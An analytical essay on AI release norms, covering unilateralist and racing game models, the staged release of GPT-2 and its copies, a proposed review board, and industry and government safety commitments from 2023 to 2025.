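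Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged the objection that many people now admired for their discoveries or disclosures acted against the opinion of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. One reply is that people remember the successes better than the failures. Another is that earlier societies discouraged independent action too strongly, and the unilateralist's curse partly offset this. Such conformity is less of a concern among AI developers today, because rivalry and profit push them towards release, as the curse does.

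The 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) included another objection that the published article left out. Conformity helps powerful groups coordinate, including some that should not. If each member of a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, the public is better off when members leave readily. The same worry applies to an agreement among leading AI companies, which might hold back a dangerous model or a cheaper competitor's useful one.

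### How people act when they can act alone

The formula assumes that people follow their own estimates without considering why others have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens if they do. In its example, 15 scientists have made the same discovery. Publishing it is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly which it is.

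A scientist who favours publishing might reason that the choice matters only if none of the other 14 publishes. If none of them would, they probably all think publication is harmful, so the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasoned like this, the scientist could learn nothing from the others' silence and should publish after all. The stable solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper then appears 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if all 15 follow their impressions. A majority vote would reduce this to about 2 per cent.

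Careful reasoning therefore helps a good deal, but much less than talking to one another. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people reason that carefully. In response, the post cites a study of US federal auctions, which found that companies adjusted sensibly for the equivalent problem.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how people actually decide in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. They gave hypothetical cases to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. People often acted when their own evidence only slightly favoured it, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. The dislike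 of sole responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, gives an idea of the size of the effect. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player gets a private clue of known reliability, and the group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B. In Baldava's approximation of the published data, players barely allowed for the size of the group. In a group of three, they wanted to be about 76 per cent sure before insisting on B, close to the ideal of 75 per cent. In a group of 40, they wanted to be about 77 per cent sure, although the ideal was 96 per cent.

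Leading AI developers are few and know that the stakes are high, so fear of blame may restrain them more than it restrained most players in the experiments. This reasoning does not apply to the many groups that can alter and repost an open-weight model. The players also all wanted the same outcome, whereas a company that releases a model also gains revenue.

### Finding the same harm five times

Liang and colleagues also argued that developers who do not share what they learn will each rediscover the same harms. This argument has no theory behind it comparable to the unilateralist's curse, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on.

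Suppose five developers' models have the same hidden fault, and each developer learns of it only after an incident that costs the company and the public H in total. Five incidents cost 5H. If the first developer warns the others in time, the total is H plus the cost of sharing, S, which includes investigating the incident and any advantage the report gives to rivals or attackers. Sharing saves money if S is less than 4H. If each incident costs $10 million and sharing costs $1 million, the total falls from $50 million to $11 million.

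Sharing could prevent at most four incidents. If each of the other developers had only a 50 per cent chance of suffering the incident, and a warning prevented it only half the time, sharing would prevent one incident on average. That would still be worth the $1 million that sharing costs, but the developer that shares pays this after its own incident has already happened, while the others and their users get the benefit. Unless it expects useful warnings in return, it may keep quiet even when sharing would save money overall.

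Sharing test results can also reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Suppose each of the five developers runs an independent test that has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault. If they pool their results, all five learn of the fault when any one test finds it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. If they do not, each has only a 30 per cent chance of knowing, and on average three or four of them unknowingly release a faulty model.

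This result also depends on the tests being independent. Five developers that run the same test with the same blind spots together have a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault, even if they share all their results. Independent judgement makes it risky for developers to decide separately, but it also makes their combined evidence valuable. Developers would do best to test separately and then share the results before anyone decides.

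Some duplication is therefore useful. It also helps to identify false alarms, because a second laboratory can check the first. Suppose one model in ten has the fault, and the test detects it 30 per cent of the time but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound models. After one alarm, the chance that the model is faulty is 40 per cent. After a second, independent alarm, it is 80 per cent. Separate discovery is useful when the first finding is uncertain, the methods differ and the repetition happens in a laboratory, but wasteful when the finding is already secure or each repetition requires another incident among the public.

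The same reasoning helps to decide when developers should follow different release policies. Suppose nobody knows which of five safeguards work, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. If all five developers adopt the same safeguard, it has a 50 per cent chance of failing everywhere, and they learn about only one option. If each tries a different safeguard, the average number of failures is the same, but there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one works and the others can copy it. To identify which one to copy, they need comparable records of how each safeguard performed.

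But the chance that at least one of the five safeguards fails is also 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the common policy. That is tolerable if a failure harms only one developer's users and the developer can correct it, but much worse if a single failure puts a dangerous model permanently in everyone's hands. Varied policies are therefore better suited to handling a chatbot's mistakes than to releasing weights with dangerous capabilities.

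### Racing, and agreeing to slow down

The developers in the models so far want only what is best for everyone, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also want to win. The n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

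A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams do not know how capable they or their rivals are, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

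When the enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill (µ) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving e lowers these chances to zero and 60 per cent. Raising µ also lowers the risk, because teams have less to gain by cutting safety when skill matters more.

In the model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With e and µ at 1, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five if teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. This result doesn't by itself count against sharing lessons, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, not about which harms to look for. A detailed incident report could reveal both, so developers might describe the hazard and the remedy but leave out evidence of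 how advanced their model is.

The most doubtful assumption is that the race ends, and that nothing the other teams do matters after that. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies might be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies in such a race would still be tempted to hurry, especially if they were close together, but they would interact repeatedly and could respond to one another's behaviour.

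Askell and colleagues worked out when two companies in this position would cooperate, meaning that each maintains an acceptable standard of safety. Suppose a company receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates and its rival does not, c if it cuts corners while its rival cooperates, and d if both cut corners. If it believes its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperation pays when:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

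With a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the left side is 4p and the right side is 4p + 1, so the company cuts corners even if it is certain that its rival will not. If a liability law reduces c, the reward for cutting corners alone, from 5 to 3, the company does better by cooperating when it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If protection for the careful company also raises b from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

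Trust and incentives therefore reinforce each other, since a law that makes cheating less profitable also gives each company a reason to trust its rival more. Repeated dealings also help because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would weaken this effect. A company that could get permanently far ahead with one advance would have little reason to protect its reputation for keeping agreements.

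Askell and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model. The most serious for release norms is the assumption that each company can see whether the other is cooperating. In practice, safety work comes in degrees, agreements can be vague, and a company might cut corners without realising it. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has tested a model properly may wrongly conclude that the rival has not, and cut its own testing in response. Outside inspectors would help even if they had no power to punish.

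### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

These models treat the value of a release as a fixed number. But when people can use an AI model or a discovery for both attack and defence, its value depends on who learns of it and what they can do about it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe assumed that publication can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against misuse. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, and partly on whether an adequate defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that AI researchers could not assume the same of their own work.

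Publishing a weakness can lower or raise the expected damage, depending on how many targets can then protect themselves. Suppose the damage is proportional to the share of attackers who know about the weakness, multiplied by the share of targets still exposed to it. If 20 per cent of attackers know about a secret software flaw and no target has repaired it, the damage is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If publication informs every attacker but leads 90 per cent of targets to install a patch, the damage falls to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. But if the weakness is a way of misusing AI against which only 10 per cent of targets can protect themselves, publication raises the damage from 0.2 to 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

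If 95 per cent of attackers already knew the method, publication would slightly reduce the damage even in the second case, from 0.95 to 0.9. This reasoning underlies the idea of marginal risk and explains why people who agree about how dangerous a capability is can still disagree about releasing it.

The calculation is weak because it requires somebody to estimate these shares before publishing. Attackers do not disclose what they know, and a defence that looks feasible may take years to reach the people who need it. The calculation also compares only two moments, but publication can raise the danger at first and lower it later, so the order in which people get access may matter as much as whether they get it.

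### Models of release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a conference paper on game theory and AI security, describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The developer first sets a release window, which determines how capable an attacker and a defender will be over time, and the two then compete. The paper starts from the observation that vulnerability disclosure has worked by giving defenders a head start. When attackers and defenders use the same AI model, the developer controls that head start through its decision to release the model.

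In this game the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on how capable both are. Giving both sides the same model at once can leave the defender working harder to keep up. Giving it to the defender first protects the defender for a time, but the developer has to weigh that protection against the drawbacks of delaying the general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same logic.

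The result assumes that the developer can tell defenders from attackers and keep the model away from attackers during the window. Keeping it away from them is easier when the model is hosted than when its weights are shared, as the LLaMA leak showed. The game also has only one developer. If a rival could release a similar model to everyone in a month, the first developer could not promise defenders more than a month's head start.

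Qi (2026) reintroduces rivalry in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a paper the author describes as preliminary. Qi assumes that two companies start developing models at the same time. Quality improves at a slowing rate, and the harm from releasing a model falls as its quality rises. The first company to release takes more than half the market. Each company would like to wait for a better model but gains by releasing just before the other.

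In Qi's worked example, the first company to release gets 70 per cent of the market. The best release time for society is 2.64. A company with no rival would release slightly earlier, at 2.40, but with a rival it releases at 0.38, when the model has reached less than a third of its full quality. Competition therefore accounts for most of the early release here, and the company's neglect of harm to outsiders accounts for only a little.

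In the model, an agreement to wait until 2.40 would give society nearly all the benefit of the ideal release date, but only if both companies' commitments were credible. Otherwise, they would still release at 0.38. A tax on harm would delay release only to 0.78, because the companies would still be racing. A minimum quality standard works best, provided that the regulator sets it correctly.

A compulsory waiting period lowers a model's quality at release if companies must stop improving the model once they submit it, because they respond by submitting it earlier. With a wait of 0.19, half the original development time, a company submits at 0.19 and still releases at 0.38, but the model has reached only 17 per cent of its full quality instead of 32. If companies can keep working on the model during the wait, the wait raises its quality. A norm that requires time for outside testing should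 therefore let developers correct what the testers find.

Qi also found that more competitors lead to earlier releases, and that competition shortens the limited stages of a staged release. Having fewer companies would then be safer, which conflicts with the usual aims of competition law.

Two problems weaken these conclusions. Qi has both companies releasing at time 0.38, but under the paper's payoff formula a company earns about 0.15 by doing so and 0.21 by letting its rival go first and waiting until 2.40. Only the first company should therefore rush, which would roughly halve the estimated loss from competition. Qi also cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within two weeks, as evidence that rivals release together. One such cluster is consistent with a race but does not show why the releases coincided.

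The more important weakness is the assumption that a better model does less harm. This is reasonable for faults such as false medical advice, which more development can reduce, but not for misuse, because further training may make a model more helpful to attackers as well as to everyone else. A developer whose model is both unreliable and useful for hacking would need extra time to correct its faults, and would still have to decide who should get access first.

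## From GPT-2 to the proposal for a review board, 2019 to 2022

Models of release timing assume that a developer can hold a system back long enough for other people to prepare. OpenAI tried this in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. At the time, AI researchers usually published their code and trained models with their papers so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI wanted an exception for GPT-2 but had no power over anyone else who could build a similar model.

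### Nine months of GPT-2

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating that step it could continue any passage. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It could write a coherent page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable.

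OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February and said the company would release only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

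| Date in 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger versions to research partners and published samples from all four |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a draft contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

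OpenAI published the second version in May partly because it judged the marginal risk to be low, since many other groups could already train something similar. Meanwhile, four universities studied the unpublished versions under contract. Cornell examined whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions.

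The Cornell researchers found that 72 per cent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates the quality of the raw output. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since the 774-million version was already available and readers found it almost as convincing.

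The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI's program recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in public use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. At lower accuracy, most flags can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones. Only about one flag in six is then right, compared with about nine in ten at 99.9 per cent accuracy.

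The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not show whether the original fear was exaggerated, because the full model had been unavailable for most of the period and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

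Some of OpenAI's expectations turned out to be wrong. Reviewing two years of offering its models through an API, OpenAI later reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had also staged GPT-2's release by size, as though a larger model were necessarily more dangerous, but in 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is about 80 times as large as the model it had held back in 2019.

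### Who followed, and who published anyway

Several teams trained models like GPT-2 that year, and each had to decide whether to respect OpenAI's schedule. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs many of their decisions, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

In late May the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover, a model that could write a fake news article to match a given headline. Readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest versions, although its lead author, Rowan Zellers, disagreed with OpenAI and thought researchers needed full access to develop defences. He also thought Grover's own detector was good enough for the time being. He told Shevlane that publishing immediately might "rub people the wrong way".

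Zellers sent the largest Grover model to researchers who emailed him, after little more than a web search for their names. His team also published Grover's training code, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. Shevlane pointed out that Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so versions of the same size were not equally dangerous.

Three other companies cooperated by withholding models of their own, for reasons that had little to do with whether GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its text generator in July. It thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully. Hugging Face also held back its larger model. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed, and that the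 company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. In August the chip maker NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, came closer to breaking the schedule. In June he announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and its secrecy had made him keener to copy GPT-2.

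The next day, OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, and some of GPT-2's creators called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still intended to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very powerful AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that delaying publication could help establish a habit of caution before anyone built something worse. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

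Leahy's decision resembled the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues had proposed, since he deferred to a shared rule while keeping most of his original opinions about GPT-2. The decision protected nobody directly, because his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. It also depended on Leahy inviting objections and on several people answering him, and OpenAI could not count on either happening with the next person.

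On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size, and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one that performed almost as well as GPT-2. They argued that an attacker could do the same. They had asked some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, but had not told OpenAI's policy team about their plans. Their project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted on versions they didn't need. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

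In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose a style, such as posts from a forum about conspiracy theories. Its creators argued that voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to prevent misuse and that publication would help people build defences. The Grover team then published its largest model too, because comparable models were already available.

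Grover, CTRL and the copies by Leahy and the Brown students all relied on Google's computing service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing how easily its chips could train large models. Researchers who had written code for those chips would also find it inconvenient to switch. NVIDIA had a similar reason to publish code that ran on its chips. Both companies therefore had a commercial interest in helping people copy GPT-2, even when other developers were willing to wait.

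### A norm or a courtesy?

Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. It delayed by about four to seven months the point when a malicious person could download a comparable model. One professor had predicted that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two, but the first good public copy took six months to appear. The sceptics were still right that OpenAI could not control the timing. OpenAI maintained that it had published the full model according to plan, though one employee admitted to Shevlane that the existence of similar models had contributed to the decision.

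The structure of AI research made a longer delay unlikely. At one major conference in 2020, the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half had only academic authors. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Companies have more, because they can review papers before publication. But they can also use this power to suppress criticism, as many people suspected Google of doing in 2020 when it asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, and Gebru left the company over the dispute.

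OpenAI also could not easily warn people about GPT-2 without appearing to boast. Progress in AI usually came in small steps, so researchers disputed whether any one model was new enough to be dangerous. Many heard OpenAI's warning as a claim to a scientific breakthrough and resented the company for briefing journalists before it briefed other scientists. By contrast, a biologist who asks for caution about a dangerous virus does not usually have to persuade colleagues that the virus is new.

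In 2019 several developers followed OpenAI's release schedule, but the Brown students and Salesforce ignored it without penalty. The schedule also depended on one company's decisions. Hugging Face, for example, had promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did, and that promise expired in November 2019. The arrangement was therefore more a courtesy than a release norm, and it lasted less than a year.

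Some developers remained cautious. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing concerns about safety and bias, and Microsoft soon withheld a language model with 17 billion. OpenAI also used a staged release for CLIP, an image-recognition model, in 2021. But after OpenAI began offering its models through an API in June 2020, companies had a more lasting reason to keep their weights private, because they could sell access to their models. From then on, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was withholding a model for safety or for profit.

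Crootof (2019), a legal scholar, had anticipated this difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. The article credited OpenAI with starting a discussion that had already influenced other developers, but warned that companies might exaggerate risks to justify keeping secrets. Crootof proposed that developers explain what a model could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could criticise weak excuses. That helps only if outsiders can check the explanation, and OpenAI had named just four research groups with access to the larger versions of GPT-2.

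### Writing the rules down

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other organisations, tried to turn the GPT-2 experience into guidance. In March 2019 it and OpenAI held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publication. One guest, a leader at a major laboratory, left keen to consider adding such a check.

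The Partnership on AI then ran a project on publication norms. It pointed out that, besides publishing or keeping quiet, a developer could wait until protections were ready, set a publication date in advance, or publish once a rival was about to do so. It also listed ways a cautious developer might suffer if others did not cooperate. A competitor might launch a similar system during the delay, a conference might reject a paper because its authors had withheld their data, and a researcher might lose credit for a discovery. Gregory Breit's wartime committee had dealt with the last problem by planning to publish physics papers with their original dates, but the Partnership had no similar system to offer.

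The project's main result was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of six recommendations for individual researchers, heads of research, and conferences and journals. Conferences could have some influence. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had already begun requiring authors to discuss the social effects of their work. But conferences have power only over people who want to publish there, and by 2021 OpenAI was distributing its most advanced language model as a commercial service, which didn't need a conference's approval.

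Salesforce had also consulted the Partnership in 2019 about the release of CTRL. Salesforce's paper described this as a review by experts drawing on values from across society. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might regret publication a year later. Salesforce answered them privately and kept its answers confidential. The staff made no recommendation, and nobody consulted the Partnership's member organisations. A shared body can improve a developer's thinking by asking such questions, but its involvement can also add credibility to a decision it has not examined.

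In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published their *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022). It asked developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm and work with people who had different perspectives. It also said workers should be able to opt out of reviewing particular material. Finally, it asked developers to publish what they learned about safety and misuse. If they gave useful detail, fewer developers might have to discover the same harms for themselves.

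According to AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models*, the principles came from experience with APIs, but the companies hoped they would also help developers of open-source models. That was optimistic, because a company cannot enforce rules of use on downloaded weights. The principles mostly concerned how to run a service responsibly and did not set a level of risk at which a company should refuse to release a model. The three companies presented them as preliminary.

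### How far policies had diverged by 2022

Developers were releasing comparable language models to the public in very different ways when Liang and colleagues surveyed their policies in May 2022. The table adds two models that came out that summer.

| Policy | Example | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher | The developer's own staff |
| API for selected users | Microsoft's academic programme | Approved academics |
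| Public API | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Customers who accepted OpenAI's terms |
| Weights on application | Meta's OPT-175B | Approved researchers |
| Open weights | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, BigScience's BLOOM, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion | Anyone with suitable computers |

These policies were partly reactions to one another, and one developer's secrecy could encourage another to publish. Meta argued that restricted access had hindered research on problems such as bias, and BigScience complained that only a few industrial laboratories could fully study the largest models. Both presented their own releases as a remedy.

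GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was far more expensive to reproduce. Nearly two years passed before Meta offered researchers the weights of a model of the same size. The cost of training had delayed copying for much longer than developers' voluntary restraint had in 2019, and no developer had to agree to wait. But other kinds of model cost less to train, and a single developer could end the delay for everyone by paying to train a model and sharing its weights.

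This soon happened with programs that generate images from written descriptions. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 through a hosted service with a waiting list and filters, while Google described Imagen in a paper but kept the model private. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. People could run it on a good home computer's graphics card, fine-tune it on pictures they chose and remove its safety filter. Its licence prohibited various harmful uses, but Stability AI could not monitor private copies.

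OpenAI and Google could still control their own models, but they could no longer keep capable image generators from the public. OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waiting list about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. It attributed the change to better safeguards, so Stable Diffusion's influence is plausible but unproven. The release also benefited artists and researchers, who could now adapt an image generator without a large company's permission. People who thought OpenAI and Google too cautious could see this as a useful correction. Whether or not it was, one company had decided for the others, and no agreement required it to consult them first.

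### The review board

Liang and colleagues had made their proposal three months before Stable Diffusion's release. They thought that the field should first settle how to make release decisions, and that agreement on particular policies could develop later. Their foundation models review board would help outside researchers get access to models, which many had wanted in 2019. It would work in five steps:

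1. A developer announces which models are available and which research questions it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, describing the purpose of the study, the access it needs and how the researcher will manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three members of the board, including the developer, review the proposal. They can question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access.
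4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

Suppose a university team wanted to find out whether a language model had memorised people's private information. The team might ask for the weights to examine the model in detail. The board could recommend that the developer keep the weights on its own computers and let the team work on them there. If the study needed only a standard test, the developer could run it for the team. The team would have to mention any related application to another company, so that the reviewers could coordinate their decisions.

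The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society, with knowledge of both the technology and its social effects. Liang and colleagues thought the public would distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with practical problems. They did not say how many seats each group should have or who would appoint the members.

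A developer could reject the board's advice, but the wider research community would know that it had. Liang and colleagues expected discussion to change some developers' minds by raising points they had missed. They also hoped that developers would join because the board would give them trusted advice, help them find outside researchers and relieve them of sole responsibility for setting release standards.

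Norms would grow out of individual decisions, much as courts develop legal rules by deciding cases. Reviewers would consider one researcher's request for one kind of access to one model, without having to agree on whether openness was good in general. As similar requests accumulated, people would learn which precautions were normally sufficient. Companies can endorse broad principles while disagreeing about what they require, and deciding case by case avoids this problem. But the approach depends on the board publishing its reasoning. Liang and colleagues favoured openness by default, but accepted that some information would have to stay confidential.

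The proposal suited its limited purpose reasonably well, but did much less about the risk that one developer could harm outsiders. The process began only when a developer invited applications, so a company could keep its model private or publish the weights without involving the board. The board would have had no role in the release of Stable Diffusion unless Stability AI had asked for one. It also would not have reviewed commercial products.

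The board's decisions might also have been a poor guide to wider releases. A rule that works for a named researcher with a security plan may not work for millions of anonymous users. Since the developer had the final say, it could turn down a study likely to embarrass it. Publicity would discourage this only if people could see enough of the study proposal to judge the refusal. Breit's committee had also given only advice, but it was backed by editors who controlled whether a physics paper appeared in print, and the proposed board had no comparable backing.

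It is unclear whether anyone ever set up the board. The following year, Solaiman's review of releases found no body responsible for setting a common release standard, so even if the board did begin work, it had not taken on that role. Reviewing every request would have taken experts a lot of time, and the developers who most needed outside scrutiny had the least reason to take part.

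## Company pledges, shared testing and the dispute over open weights, 2023 to 2025

Liang and colleagues had wanted reviewers to build release norms one case at a time. From 2023, governments instead asked companies to sign general promises about how they would test and release their models. Several companies also formed an association, the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2025 many companies signed a European code backed by law. These arrangements covered commercial products, which the proposed review board would not have covered, but most let each company judge whether it had kept its promises.

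### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, including Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), included red-teaming before major public releases, which means having staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. Testers would check whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself. Companies would also publish a report on each significant release, including its safety tests and limitations.

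The commitments set no level of risk at which a company had to hold a model back. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a model that fell outside it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own previous best. The commitment to protect model weights covered only weights a company meant to keep private. Meta could therefore sign in July and go on publishing weights, as it had with Llama 2 earlier that week.

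In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Besides the leading American developers, they included Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which the companies also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below their thresholds. The White House commitments did not include this promise.

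Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while releasing very different models. Companies could also revise their approach if they explained the change publicly.

The European Union went further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. A company that signs it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. The company may release the model only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable and has sent a report justifying that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

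If the risks are too high, the company has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code's examples of safeguards include two kinds of staged release: giving API access to vetted users first, and delaying the publication of weights. Under rules borrowed from computer security, companies normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including a version with few safeguards, and may not block publication of a finding for more than 30 working days unless publication would be unusually dangerous.

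The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

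| Agreement | Who joined | What it requires before a release | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Red-teaming and a public report | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Risks below thresholds that the company sets | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | 21 companies, and xAI in part | Risks that the company can justify as acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | Fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |

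The fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office gained the power to impose them on 2 August 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can also demand access to a model and order a company to reduce its risks. The European Commission has said it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Companies can be fined whether or not they sign the Code. The Code therefore has something like the government backing that gave INPO's private criticism of nuclear operators its force.

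### How well companies kept their promises

Even a specific promise could be hard to enforce. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

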